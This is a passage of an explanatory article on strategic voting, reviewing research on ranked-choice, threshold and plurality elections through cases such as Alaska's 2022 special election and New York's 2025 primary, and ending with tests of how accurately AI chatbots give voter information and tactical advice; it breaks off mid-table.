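Walsh's manipulator is a single voter. Campaigns want to know how many votes they need and where, which takes more computation but can now also be done quickly. In *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024) used a ranked-choice poll on the 2024 Republican presidential primary, with 13 candidates, to find the smallest number of extra ballots that would get a candidate to a given result. Their method first discarded at least seven candidates who could not affect the result with any realistic number of extra votes. It then found the best strategies in 21 seconds on a laptop, compared with an estimated 1,186 days without the shortcuts.

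A campaign might never think of some of those strategies. If the poll was exactly right, Ron DeSantis or Vivek Ramaswamy could have overtaken Nikki Haley with fewer extra votes if those votes had gone to Chris Christie than if they had been first-place votes for themselves. In a 2020 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the runner-up needed 2,192 more first-choice votes to win, but would also have won if the third-placed candidate had received 798 more.

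These are push-over tactics on a large scale, and they carry the usual risk that, if the poll is slightly off, the extra votes may elect the candidate who was supposed to lose. Deshpande and colleagues prove that adding first-place votes for yourself is the only kind of vote addition that is certain not to backfire. When polls are uncertain, a more complex strategy may therefore be worse than simply adding first-place votes for yourself, even if a computer can find the complex strategy quickly.

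The difficulty of computing a strategic vote was never much of a barrier in small elections, and an assistant that can write and run a short program removes what was left of it for ordinary voters. It is less clear whether a language model can get the answer right without such a program. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this with 600 small elections under five rules, including plurality, approval and ranked-choice voting. A program tries every ballot the model could cast to determine whether a dishonest one would get a better result and, if so, which is best. The team has so far published the program's baselines but no scores for language models.

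### When the voter knows too little

Every calculation so far assumes that someone knows the other ballots or has a detailed poll. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) measured how well strategic voting works when a voter knows less. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote strategically under eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates.

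Each network received one voter's ratings of the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the other voters, such as how many first choices each candidate had, which candidate would win each head-to-head contest, or just who would win if everyone voted sincerely. The network then chose a ranking to submit. Its score was the average gain over a sincere ballot, as a share of the gap between the voter's ratings of their best and worst candidates. The gain could be negative. For comparison, the researchers calculated what an ideal manipulator would achieve with full knowledge of the ballots.

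The Borda count was easy to exploit, even for small networks with limited information. Ranked-choice voting was quite resistant. The ideal manipulator did well against it, so opportunities to manipulate existed, but a voter with partial information had trouble finding them.

Two lesser-known methods did best overall. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest result in any loop where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Both always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the example with one hundred voters, both would elect M on sincere ballots, so R's supporters would not need to compromise. L's supporters might try to bury M below R, but under Minimax this could never elect L, and R would win if 19 or more of them did it.

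Knowing who would win each head-to-head contest was much more useful than knowing first-choice totals. First-choice totals helped against plurality, but with six candidates they were not enough to exploit any other method, except perhaps Borda very slightly. With head-to-head information, large enough networks gained against all eight methods when the researchers drew voters' ratings at random or made rankings resemble one another. But when the researchers placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map of opinions, even the best networks couldn't gain against Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. Under ranked-choice voting, knowing only who would win if everyone voted sincerely was enough to achieve 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain.

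Election polls mostly report first choices. That is enough for an assistant to give reasonable tactical advice under plurality, but for a crowded ranked-choice race it would also need to know voters' lower preferences. Unless it can find a poll that reports them, it should probably say that it lacks this information and suggest a sincere ballot.

The study is a limited guide to public elections because each network controlled a single vote and everyone else voted sincerely. In a city or a country, a tactic works only if many people adopt it together. The study's method also can't handle more than six candidates, and the networks achieved a smaller share of the ideal gain as the number rose from three to six. Complexity was again a poor guide to whether a voting rule can be manipulated in practice, since the networks learned to gain against Nanson under two of the three ways of generating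 voters, even though it is NP-hard to manipulate as candidates increase.

### Thresholds and lent votes

In a proportional system with a threshold, the tactic depends on whether a party will reach it, and a large share of votes can go to parties that don't. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19.8% of French votes in the 2019 European election were lost this way, as were 22% in the German state of Saarland in 2022. In Turkey's 2002 election, which had a 10% threshold, 46% of votes were lost, and a party with 34% of the vote won almost two thirds of the seats.

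Supporters of small parties therefore have a reason to vote for a larger one. Before the 2024 European election, Delemazure and colleagues asked two samples of French voters how they would vote under the actual rules and how they would rank the parties if they could. The researchers estimate that between 5% and 29% of voters abandoned a smaller favourite party for a larger one.

Supporters of large parties sometimes do the reverse and lend their vote to a small ally that might miss the threshold, which political scientists call coalition insurance voting. In the earlier example, five votes lent by party A's supporters were just enough to bring its ally B into parliament and beat their opponent C. With only four, B would have stayed out and A would still have lost those four votes. A lender therefore needs to know how close B is to the threshold and how many other people are lending, but polls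 are seldom accurate to half a percentage point.

Letting voters name a second party, which would receive their vote if their first choice missed the threshold, would remove much of the need for both tactics. If B's 45 supporters all named A second, A would have 505 votes to C's 495, and nobody would need to lend a vote. Parties and reformers in Germany have discussed this idea for years, and three states considered laws to introduce it between 2013 and 2015 but did not adopt them.

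How much room remains for strategic voting depends on the details of the rule. In the simplest version, a party enters parliament only if enough voters rank it first, and every other ballot goes to the highest-ranked party that got in. Delemazure and colleagues prove that this version is strategy-proof in several politically plausible situations, though not in all. Another version repeatedly eliminates the smallest party, as in ranked-choice voting, so that small allies can pool their votes. In the worst case, this version is not strategy-proof even in those situations.

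### The tactic that suits each rule

Under approval voting, unlike plurality, voters can support a compromise candidate without withdrawing support from their favourite. If everyone in the electorate of one hundred ticks only their favourite, L wins with 40. If 16 of R's supporters also tick M, M wins with 41, and R keeps all 35 ticks. Ticking your favourite can never hurt that candidate. The difficult choice is whether to tick your second choice too, because that candidate might then beat your favourite.

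| Rule | Main tactic | What the voter needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Desert a favourite who can't win for the better of the leading candidates | Which candidates are in contention |
| Top-two primary | Compromise in the first round on someone who can win the second, or push a weak opponent into it | Who is close to second place, and who would win each possible final |
| Ranked-choice voting | Rank a compromise first if the favourite would reach the final count and lose; a push-over vote is possible but risky | The likely order of elimination, and voters' lower preferences |
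| Approval voting | Tick an acceptable contender as well, or leave out a second choice who threatens the favourite | Which candidates are in contention, and whether the favourite is one of them |
| Borda count | Bury the favourite's strongest rival below weaker candidates | Who the strongest rival is, and how many others are burying the same candidate |
| Proportional with a threshold | Desert a party that will miss the threshold, or lend a vote to a small coalition partner close to it | How near each small party is to the threshold, and which parties would govern together |

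## How often strategy would have paid in ranked-choice elections

Voters usually hear that they should rank the candidates honestly on a ranked ballot. FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, tells voters in its online *Ranked choice voting FAQ* to "rank your favorite candidate first, your second favorite second, and so on".

Election offices make a narrower promise. NYC Votes' official guide, *How to fill out your Ranked Choice ballot*, says that ranking other candidates "does not harm your 1st choice". Multnomah County's *Voting with an RCV Ballot*, for voters in and around Portland, Oregon, says the same.

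Under every reasonable voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by voting strategically, so FairVote's advice must sometimes be wrong. Researchers can't determine how often from theory, but they can check, because many American election offices publish an anonymised record of every ballot.

### What the advice gets right

The election offices are right, because a second choice counts only after the first is eliminated. But their promise is about how many candidates to rank, not which one to put first.

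Voters can follow FairVote's broader advice without reading polls, so a bad poll can't make it backfire. The advice works particularly well for supporters of minor candidates, whose ballots usually transfer while their other choices are still in the race.

FairVote overstates its reason, though, when it says that if your first choice can't win, "your vote counts for your next choice". If your favourite reaches the final count and loses, as R did in the election with one hundred voters, your vote never transfers to your next choice.

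Multnomah County's tip that voters rank only candidates whose election they support is also doubtful. A voter who follows it and dislikes both likely finalists would have no say between them, even if they dislike one much more than the other.

### 182 elections without a first-round majority

The largest test of how often honest voters missed a better result is *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, by the mathematicians Graham-Squire and McCune (2023). They collected the ballots from 182 single-winner elections, mostly for city offices. They left out elections that a candidate won on first choices alone, because the problems they were looking for can't arise there. Their program changed groups of ballots, recounted them and checked whether the winner changed.

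| Failure | What it means | Elections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Voters who preferred a certain loser to the winner could have elected that loser by ranking them first | 7 | 3.8% |
| Upward monotonicity | The winner would have lost if some voters had ranked the winner higher | 3 | 1.6% |
| Spoiler | The winner would have changed if one or more losing candidates had not stood | 3 | 1.6% |
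| Downward monotonicity | A loser would have won if some voters had ranked that loser lower | 2 | 1.1% |
| Condorcet | A candidate who would have beaten every rival head-to-head lost | 2 | 1.1% |
| No-show | Some voters would have got a better result by staying at home | 1 | 0.5% |

The article's text mentions six compromise failures, but its list of elections contains seven, which matches the 3.8%.

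Only some of these failures mean that voters missed a chance to gain. A compromise failure does, and a Condorcet failure normally includes a compromise failure, because the voters who preferred the Condorcet winner to the actual winner would usually have been a majority if they had all ranked that candidate first. An upward monotonicity failure shows only that a push-over vote could have worked in a slightly different electorate. In the actual election, the winner's supporters already had the result they wanted, and the voters who could have changed it would have had to move the winner up their ballots.

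A downward monotonicity failure means that a push-over vote would have worked in the actual election. One example is the 2020 San Francisco race that Deshpande and colleagues analysed. When three candidates were left, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, and Melgar won. If 800 voters who ranked Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar third had swapped their first two choices, Melgar would have been eliminated instead, and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363.

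Four more such votes would have elected Nguyen, but the voters casting them would still have been better off, because they preferred Nguyen to Melgar. The race therefore also fits Graham-Squire and McCune's definition of a compromise failure, although they don't list it as one. They searched for compromises by adapting a program that they warn can miss some monotonicity and no-show failures. Counting this race would bring the total to eight, or 4.4%.

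If every voter who preferred the compromise candidate to the winner had joined in, the compromise tactic would still have worked in only three of the seven listed elections: Alaska in August 2022, Burlington in 2009 and a Minneapolis council race in 2021. In the others, such as Pierce County in 2008, it would have failed if too few or too many voters had used it.

All these rates would be lower if the researchers had included elections with a first-round majority, and they think there were at least 100 of those. FairVote reports that the Condorcet winner won 99.6% of American ranked-choice races between 2004 and 2026. FairVote appears to divide a similar handful of failures by a much larger number of races, so its result differs less from the 1.1% failure rate than it seems to.

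### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska first used ranked-choice voting in a special election to replace Congressman Don Young, who had died. The three candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Palin, a former governor, was nationally known and polarising.

Peltola received 75,799 first-choice votes, Palin 58,974 and Begich 53,810. Officials eliminated Begich and transferred 27,070 of his ballots to Palin and 15,478 to Peltola. The other 11,262 ranked nobody else. Peltola won 91,277 to 86,044.

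The 34,078 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last could have done better. They got their last choice, and their second choices never counted because Palin was still in the final round. Palin had led Begich by 5,164 votes. Each of them who moved Begich above Palin would have cut that lead by two, so 2,583 of them could have put Begich ahead of her.

| Candidate | Ballots as cast, first count | Ballots as cast, final count | 2,583 put Begich first, first count | 2,583 put Begich first, final count |
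|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | 53,810 | out | 56,393 | 87,888 |
| Palin | 58,974 | 86,044 | 56,391 | out |
| Peltola | 75,799 | 91,277 | 75,799 | 79,458 |

Graham-Squire and McCune use 5,400 voters in this example, about twice as many as necessary. The tactic would also have worked if all 34,078 voters had used it. The final count would have been the same, because ballots that stayed with Palin would have passed to Begich anyway after she was eliminated.

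If fewer than 2,583 voters had tried it, Begich would still have been eliminated first. Their ballots would have returned to Palin, and Peltola would have won by the same margin as before. This was therefore a safe strategic vote, meaning it can't leave the voters who use it worse off, however many like-minded voters join in, provided everyone else votes sincerely.

Begich was the Condorcet winner. Voters ranked him above Palin by 101,229 to 63,621 and above Peltola by 87,888 to 79,458. The article's text gives his total against Peltola as 93,052, but the ballots in its table add up to 87,888.

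Changing some of the same ballots gives two stranger results. If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin, Begich, Peltola had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have won. Their votes for Palin eliminated Begich, the only Republican who could have beaten Peltola. Peltola would also have lost if 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would have dropped to third place, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,888 to 85,458 in the final count.

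Compromise was the only one of these tactics worth recommending to a voter. Staying at home would have taken twice as many people as ranking Begich first to achieve the same result, and the 6,000 new Peltola voters would have been trying to elect her, not to make her lose.

### The rerun in November

Alaska held the regular election for the same seat three months later. The same three candidates ran, along with Chris Bye, who got less than 2% of the vote. By then, Palin's supporters could look up what had gone wrong in August.

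Voters don't seem to have changed their behaviour much. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich, and Peltola beat her by a wider margin. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that few voters reacted strategically, even with an election three months earlier to serve as a poll. But 67% of voters in the House race did rank more than one candidate, according to FairVote's *Analysis from Alaska's RCV elections in November 2022*.

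The rerun is weaker evidence about voters' tactical skill than it seems. Peltola had gained support, probably because turnout was higher, and she was now the Condorcet winner, so Begich would have lost to her in the final count, as Palin did. The vote totals don't show how many of Palin's supporters expected this, how many never considered a compromise, and how many simply wanted to vote for Palin.

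An adviser working from the August ballots would have told Palin's supporters to rank Begich first in November. The tactic would have failed, but it would have done them little harm because Palin was going to lose anyway.

### Burlington, 2009

The other Condorcet failure was in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. With three candidates left, Wright had 3,297 votes, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Officials eliminated Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. Yet Montroll would have beaten either of them head-to-head.

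As in Alaska, supporters of the candidate who lost in the final count, Wright, had a reason to compromise. If 372 of the 1,513 voters who ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss third had put Montroll first instead, Wright would have been eliminated and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477. This compromise was also safe, because the final count would have been the same if all 1,513 had made it.

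A single failure can matter a great deal to a city, even if such failures are rare nationally. Burlington narrowly repealed ranked-choice voting in 2010 and brought it back in 2020 with nearly two-thirds of the vote.

Both elections had three strong candidates, and the one most voters found acceptable came third on first choices. A voter who sees that pattern in advance, and whose favourite is likely to lose the final count, has good reason to question the usual advice. Graham-Squire and McCune think Alaska was the only election in their collection where voters could plausibly have worked this out. It had only three candidates, and Palin's weakness against a moderate Democrat was fairly predictable.

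### Added ballots and unfinished ballots

*Simpler Than You Think* (2026), a newer study of 110 elections, reaches an even more reassuring conclusion, but about a different question. It uses ballots from 54 New York City Democratic primaries in 2021, 52 Alaskan elections in 2024 and four three-seat Portland council elections. Its program builds on Deshpande and colleagues' method for finding the fewest extra ballots that would elect a losing candidate, and checks whether all those ballots rank that candidate first or some support a rival.

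In most cases, losing candidates would have needed the fewest extra ballots to win if those ballots supported them directly. When the researchers allowed extra ballots worth up to 20% of the vote, no losing candidate in the 106 single-winner elections could have won with fewer by helping a rival. With larger additions, helping a rival would have reduced the number needed in 11 New York races, though sometimes only slightly. It would have lowered the extra ballots needed from 27.9% of the vote to 27.4% for one candidate in District 18, and from 27.0% to 20.3% in District 23.

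These results show how campaigns can use new supporters, but not whether existing voters should misreport their preferences, because the program never changes a ballot already cast. Alaska's 2022 special election, which is not in this collection, shows the difference. The fewest new ballots that would have elected Begich were 5,165 ranking him first, and the fewest that would have elected Palin were 5,234 ranking her first. The election was perfectly simple by this measure, yet 34,078 voters had a reason not to rank their favourite first.

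*Simpler Than You Think* argues that the number of ballots that would have to be added to change a result is an upper limit on the number of existing ballots that would have to change. That seems right, so the added-ballot figures can overstate how many voters would need to switch. In Alaska, half as many switched ballots as added ones would have been enough.

The study is more useful on exhausted ballots. In 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, so many ballots dropped out of the count that the winner finished with less than half of all ballots cast. These included 57 of the 72 elections where the rules stopped voters from ranking every candidate, and 38 of the other 110. These figures make it seem that incomplete ballots often decide elections.

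To find out, the researchers filled in the missing rankings, using several models of what the voters might have wanted. One model copied the rankings of people with the same first choice who had completed their ballots. In 107 of the 110 elections, a different winner was very unlikely. The three exceptions were all extremely close:

- In New York's 2021 mayoral primary, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes, and more than 140,000 ballots had dropped out. Garcia would probably have won if voters had completed them.
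- The 2021 primary for Queens borough president had a margin of 0.5%.
- The 2024 race for Alaska's House District 28 had a margin of 0.1%.

The two New York results changed only in models that took account of each voter's first choice. Those models are more believable than ones in which Adams and Garcia supporters rank the other candidates alike, but they still rely on the assumption that voters who stop ranking early have similar preferences to those who continue.

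New York's five-ranking limit was not the cause in the mayoral race, because enough of the voters whose ballots dropped out of the count had not used all five rankings.

In these two collections, advice to rank more candidates would have changed the result about as often (3 in 110 elections) as a well-judged compromise (7 in 182), and that advice is much easier to get right. The comparison of rates is rough because the elections differ and the first figure depends on guesses about missing preferences.

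### Ranked-choice voting compared with plurality

Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki studied how much any one voter stood to gain from voting strategically, which a count of the elections that voters could have changed doesn't show. They summarise the results in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there* on the JOP Blog.

Researchers took the preferences of about 220,000 people from 160 election surveys and imagined each group voting under plurality and then under ranked-choice voting. For each person, they calculated how much better the expected result would be with the best ballot than with a sincere one. They repeated this with different assumptions about how well voters could predict the election and how many others voted strategically.

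When voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others voted strategically, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times higher under plurality than under ranked-choice voting. The difference grew when predictions were less precise and strategic voting was more common. This supports the reformers' claim that ranked-choice voting reduces the pressure to abandon a favourite. In earlier computer simulations of eight voting rules, Green-Armytage's *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2011) also found that ranked-choice voting was the least vulnerable to strategy overall and that plurality was the most vulnerable to compromise votes.

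However, Eggers and Nowacki found that when people could predict the result precisely and everyone else voted sincerely, more voters could gain from strategy under ranked-choice voting than under plurality. Each of them gained less, so the average gain across all voters was still lower. These opportunities tended to disappear when predictions became less precise or other voters became strategic.

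With better forecasts, advisers would find more chances for a voter to gain from strategy under ranked-choice voting, but those chances depend on other voters not acting on similar forecasts.

Baltz (2023), in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote*, disagrees that ranked-choice voting weakens the incentive to vote strategically. He calculated the chance that a single ballot changes the winner, for any number of candidates, and found it very similar under the two systems. He concludes that neither encourages strategic voting more than the other.

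His calculation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compares voting with not voting, whereas a strategic voter needs to compare an insincere ballot with a sincere one. A Palin supporter could have the same chance of casting a decisive ballot under both systems but more reason to vote insincerely under one of them. Baltz also assumes that candidates' totals in different rounds are independent, which he admits is not entirely reasonable. Eggers and Nowacki measure the gain from strategy directly, so their comparison is the better guide.

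### New York's 2025 mayoral primary

Most tactical advice in real ranked-choice campaigns is about which candidates to rank and which to leave off. In New York's Democratic primary in June 2025, voters could rank up to five of the eleven candidates, and former governor Andrew Cuomo was the early favourite. Three months before the vote, Gothamist's *NYC progressives want to beat Adams and Cuomo* (2025) reported that left-leaning voters and candidates would need to unite around a slate of five.

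A campaign called DREAM ("Don't Rank Evil Andrew for Mayor") promoted such a slate. Both DREAM and the Working Families Party recommended Zohran Mamdani, Brad Lander, Adrienne Adams and Zellnor Myrie, and DREAM added Michael Blake in the last days of the race. Mamdani and Lander also endorsed each other, saying they wanted to stop Cuomo, Good Morning America reported.

Grand Street Dems, a local Democratic club, gave the most openly tactical advice. In its *2025 GSD Ranked Choice Voting Guide* (2025), the club told voters to choose the five candidates most likely to face Cuomo in the final round. It warned that anyone who ranked only one or two might have no say in the final count.

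Hardly any of this required an insincere ballot. Like the earlier voter with five long-shot favourites, voters only had to include one likely finalist and rank the candidates in their true order of preference.

Voters seem to have followed much of it. FairVote's *New York City cast vote record* reports that 76% of people whose first choice was on the slate ranked another of its members second, while 6% ranked Cuomo second. Of Mamdani's voters, 65% put Lander second. A smaller share of Lander's voters, 40%, put Mamdani second, though 61% ranked Mamdani above Cuomo and only 20% ranked Cuomo above Mamdani.

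Overall, 78% of voters ranked more than one candidate and 48% filled all five places. Only 55% of those who put Cuomo first ranked anyone else. Ranking only Cuomo did not hurt the rest, since he reached the final count.

Although only 80% of voters ranked Mamdani or Cuomo first, 95% ranked at least one of them. FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting in New York City's 2025 Primaries* (2025) counts 159,619 people in that gap, who ranked someone else first but still helped choose between the finalists. FairVote presents this as a success for the voting system it promotes, but the calculation is simple and uses official ballot records.

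It is harder to show that the tactics changed the result. DREAM for NYC's *Final Results* (2025) cited the 54% of voters who left Cuomo off their ballots as evidence that "DREAM worked." Many of them would have left him off anyway, and the campaign did not estimate how many.

The official count gives some idea of what the campaign would have had to achieve to affect the outcome. According to the New York City Board of Elections' *Official Ranked Choice Rounds* (2025), Mamdani had 469,755 votes before the last transfer. He then received another 103,414 from eliminated candidates and beat Cuomo by 573,169 to 443,229. Mamdani would still have won if all of those transferred ballots had dropped out of the count. For Cuomo to win with the same first choices, at least 64,971 of the transferred ballots would have had to go to him instead. The campaign may also have influenced first choices, which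 this calculation doesn't account for.

Mamdani was also the Condorcet winner, so Cuomo's supporters had no other candidate who would have beaten Mamdani in the final count. Lander and Adams would each have beaten Cuomo head-to-head, despite having far fewer first choices. If one of them had been Cuomo's main rival instead of Mamdani, ranking a compromise candidate first might have mattered. In the actual race, a sincere ballot that included one of the two finalists did as much for most voters as a tactical ballot could have.

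Emerson College Polling's last poll would have been enough to give that advice. It had Cuomo ahead on first choices by 36.4% to 33.7%, and Mamdani winning the final count by 51.8% to 48.2%. The poll had the wrong first-choice leader and greatly understated Mamdani's final margin, but it had the right two finalists.

### What the ballots can't show

These studies, except the surveys and simulations, treat ballots as voters' true preferences, but some of the ballots were probably strategic. If the six R supporters in the hundred-voter example had compromised successfully, a researcher would see 31 first-choice votes for M and a win for M, the Condorcet winner, and would record no compromise failure even though strategy had decided the result.

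So the 3.8% includes only the chances that voters missed, not those they took. It also leaves out preferences that voters didn't put on their ballots. In Alaska, 21,237 people ranked only Palin, and Graham-Squire and McCune treat them as indifferent between Begich and Peltola, though some surely preferred one to the other. A survey that asked people for their true ranking as well as their ballot would help with both problems, as it did when Delemazure and colleagues surveyed French voters.

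Strategic ballots can also create failures. If some of Palin's voters had ranked her first only because they wrongly thought Begich had no chance, they would have helped cause the failure in Alaska. The 3.8% could therefore be too high or too low, although too low seems more likely.

### What voters could have known beforehand

A researcher who has every ballot knows which candidate came third and by how much, but voters have only polls. Rosenman and Liang (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, drew random samples from the real Alaska ballots to test how much voters could have learned from a poll. These samples were better than any real poll because every voter was equally likely to be included and nobody changed their mind afterwards.

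The samples were still often wrong. In samples of fewer than about 50 people, Begich won more often than anyone else, although he was eliminated first in the real count. In samples of 150 or 200, Palin won about 28% of the time. The two deciding margins, Palin's lead over Begich and Peltola's lead over Palin, were each about three points. Even in a two-candidate race with a true gap of three points, only about 83% of polls with 1,000 respondents would show the right candidate ahead.

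More candidates don't always make prediction harder. In New York's 2021 primary, the minor candidates could be eliminated in almost any order without changing the winner, because Andrew Yang in fourth place was well ahead of them and well behind the top three. The winner depended on whether Garcia or Maya Wiley came third. In samples of 1,354 voters, the size of a real poll by the firm Data for Progress, Adams won 68% of the time. The real poll showed Garcia and Wiley tied, and Adams beating Wiley in the final round but losing to Garcia. The firm called the race too close to call.

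A Palin supporter in August 2022 would have needed two forecasts. Let p be Palin's chance of beating Peltola in the final count and q be Begich's. Suppose the voter values a win for Palin at 1, a win for Peltola at 0 and a win for Begich at u, somewhere in between. If her ballot decides which Republican reaches the final, ranking Begich first is the better choice when

q × u > p

We now know from the ballots that Palin would lose and Begich would win, so p is 0 and q is 1. Compromise then looks right for anyone who preferred Begich to Peltola even slightly. Before the election, a reasonable voter might have put p at 0.3 and q at 0.7, in which case she should compromise only if u is above about 0.43. A supporter who liked Begich much less than Palin would therefore have been right to stay with Palin, even though Peltola won.

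Published polls rarely provide the numbers for this calculation. Rosenman and Liang want pollsters to report each candidate's chance of winning, which they estimate by simulating thousands of electorates consistent with the poll. All fourteen polls they examined from New York's 2021 and 2025 mayoral primaries gave a margin of error, but only FairVote's 2021 poll also used simulations to measure uncertainty.

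## Whether an assistant can give correct tactical advice

The Palin supporter deciding whether to rank Begich first needed two forecasts and a sense of how much she liked him. Other tactical voters likewise need to know how strong their preferences are as well as their order, and how close each contest is, allowing for errors in the polls. On a ranked ballot, they also need some idea of where other people's later choices will go. An assistant advising them must also know who is on the ballot and how officials will count the votes. Researchers have tested assistants on some of these tasks far more than on others.

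### The calculation under plurality

Under plurality, one vote can change the winner only if two candidates are level at the top or a single vote apart. The value of voting for candidate i is therefore a sum over i's rivals:

V(i) = Σ p(i,j) × (u(i) − u(j))

Here p(i,j) is the chance of a near-tie for first place between i and a rival j, and u is how much the voter would value each candidate's win. The best vote is the one with the highest total.

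Suppose a voter values a win for A at 10, for B at 6 and for C at 0. Polls put B and C well ahead of A. Let the chance of a near-tie be 40 in a million between B and C, 4 in a million between A and C, and 2 in a million between A and B.

| Vote for | Calculation | Value (millionths of a point) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × (10 − 6) + 4 × (10 − 0) | 48 |
| B | 2 × (6 − 10) + 40 × (6 − 0) | 232 |
| C | 4 × (0 − 10) + 40 × (0 − 6) | −280 |

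B is the best vote, although the voter prefers A. The gap between B and A, 184, is the voter's tactical incentive τ, a measure that Eggers and Vivyan calculated for British voters.

Suppose the voter values B at 1 instead of 6. A vote for A is then worth 58 and a vote for B only 22, so the voter should stay with A. Voting for B becomes the better choice only when the voter values B above about 1.8. The voter ranks the candidates in the same order in both cases, so an assistant given only that order can't determine which advice is right.

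A bad forecast can also reverse the answer. If B is worth 6 but the polls have underestimated A's support, so that the chance of a near-tie between A and C is really 30 in a million, a vote for A is worth 308 and beats a vote for B. An assistant that takes "B and C are ahead" to mean "A can't win" has in effect set the chances of a near-tie between A and B and between A and C to zero.

### Whom to back against Spencer Pratt

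In a top-two primary, the near-tie that matters is between second and third place. Claude advised Mia Taylor to vote for Karen Bass rather than Nithya Raman to stop Spencer Pratt, and this makes that advice harder to defend than it first appears.

Washington Examiner's *Bass advances to runoff in Los Angeles mayoral election* cites a poll of likely voters by the University of California, Berkeley, and the Los Angeles Times. Fox LA's *LA mayoral primary* gives an early count. The table shows both alongside the final result.

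| | Bass | Raman | Pratt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of likely voters | 26% | 25% | 22% |
| Early count | 35% | 22% | 30% |
| Final result | 34.3% | 29.0% | 25.5% |

Pratt could be kept out only if Bass and Raman both finished ahead of him, so a voter who wanted this helped most by voting for whichever of the two was more at risk of finishing behind him. In all three rows that was Raman. She beat Pratt by 29,804 votes in the final count, while Bass beat him by 74,616. Raman had at one stage been six points behind him, according to CBS News' *Nithya Raman defeats Spencer Pratt to face Karen Bass*.

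Before the vote, the choice was less clear. Bass led Raman by only a point in the poll, so Bass could have finished third instead. If the candidates' polling errors were independent, each with a standard deviation of three points, a vote for Raman was about 1.5 times as likely as a vote for Bass to decide whether Pratt advanced. With a standard deviation of four points, the ratio was about 1.3.

If Taylor's aim was to keep Pratt out of the final, Claude's advice was therefore probably the weaker of two reasonable votes. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports the advice but not the reasons for it. Claude may have applied the logic of plurality voting, where opponents of a candidate should unite behind the strongest rival.

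Pratt used that logic himself. PBS reports that before the polls closed he called the contest a two-person race between him and Bass, and said a vote for Raman or another candidate, Adam Miller, would be wasted. But if he was right about the standings, Bass was already safe, and voters who wanted to keep Pratt out could only do so by voting for someone who could overtake him.

For a voter who cares only that Pratt does not become mayor, the first round also matters because it may choose his opponent in November. Suppose Pratt would have a 20% chance of beating Bass in a final. On the same poll, with the same three-point errors, a vote for Raman remains the better choice unless Pratt's chance of beating Raman is above about 25%. Above that, Bass is the better choice, because the greater risk of Pratt winning a final against Raman outweighs Raman's advantage in the first round.

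So Claude's answer could have been right for this goal if there was good reason to think Bass was the stronger opponent. An assistant would need polls of both possible finals to know whether she was. Raman beat Bass by 54.9% to 45.1% in the actual final, but that result doesn't show how either would have done against a Republican.

Pratt's loss is not evidence that the advice was good. Taylor's vote would not have changed the result whichever of the two she chose, but the same advice given to many thousands of voters could have. The assistant would have done better to ask what her goal was, tell her that second place was probably between Raman and Pratt, and say how sure it was.

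### Getting the ballot right

Tactical advice is no use to a voter if the assistant has the wrong race. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. The chatbots did not name the address's congressional district in 48% of the guides, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about four in ten guides named the right district.

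Some of the errors would ruin any tactical advice. Claude listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate in Wyoming, when Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Google's AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district and said that Steny Hoyer, who had announced his retirement in January, was running there.

Amazon told the Post that it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Anthropic and OpenAI cited their partnerships with Democracy Works, and Google said its systems check AI Mode's claims against trusted data. OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT handled these requests after the newspaper contacted it.

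Innovating for the Public Good, a group founded by Page Gardner, ran a much larger test than the Post's. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

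Some of the questions asked who was projected to win, which is closer to what a tactical voter needs to know, but Gardner gives no separate error rate for those.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, tested six models with web search switched on, using 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%.

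The published error rates vary a great deal:

| Test | Date | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
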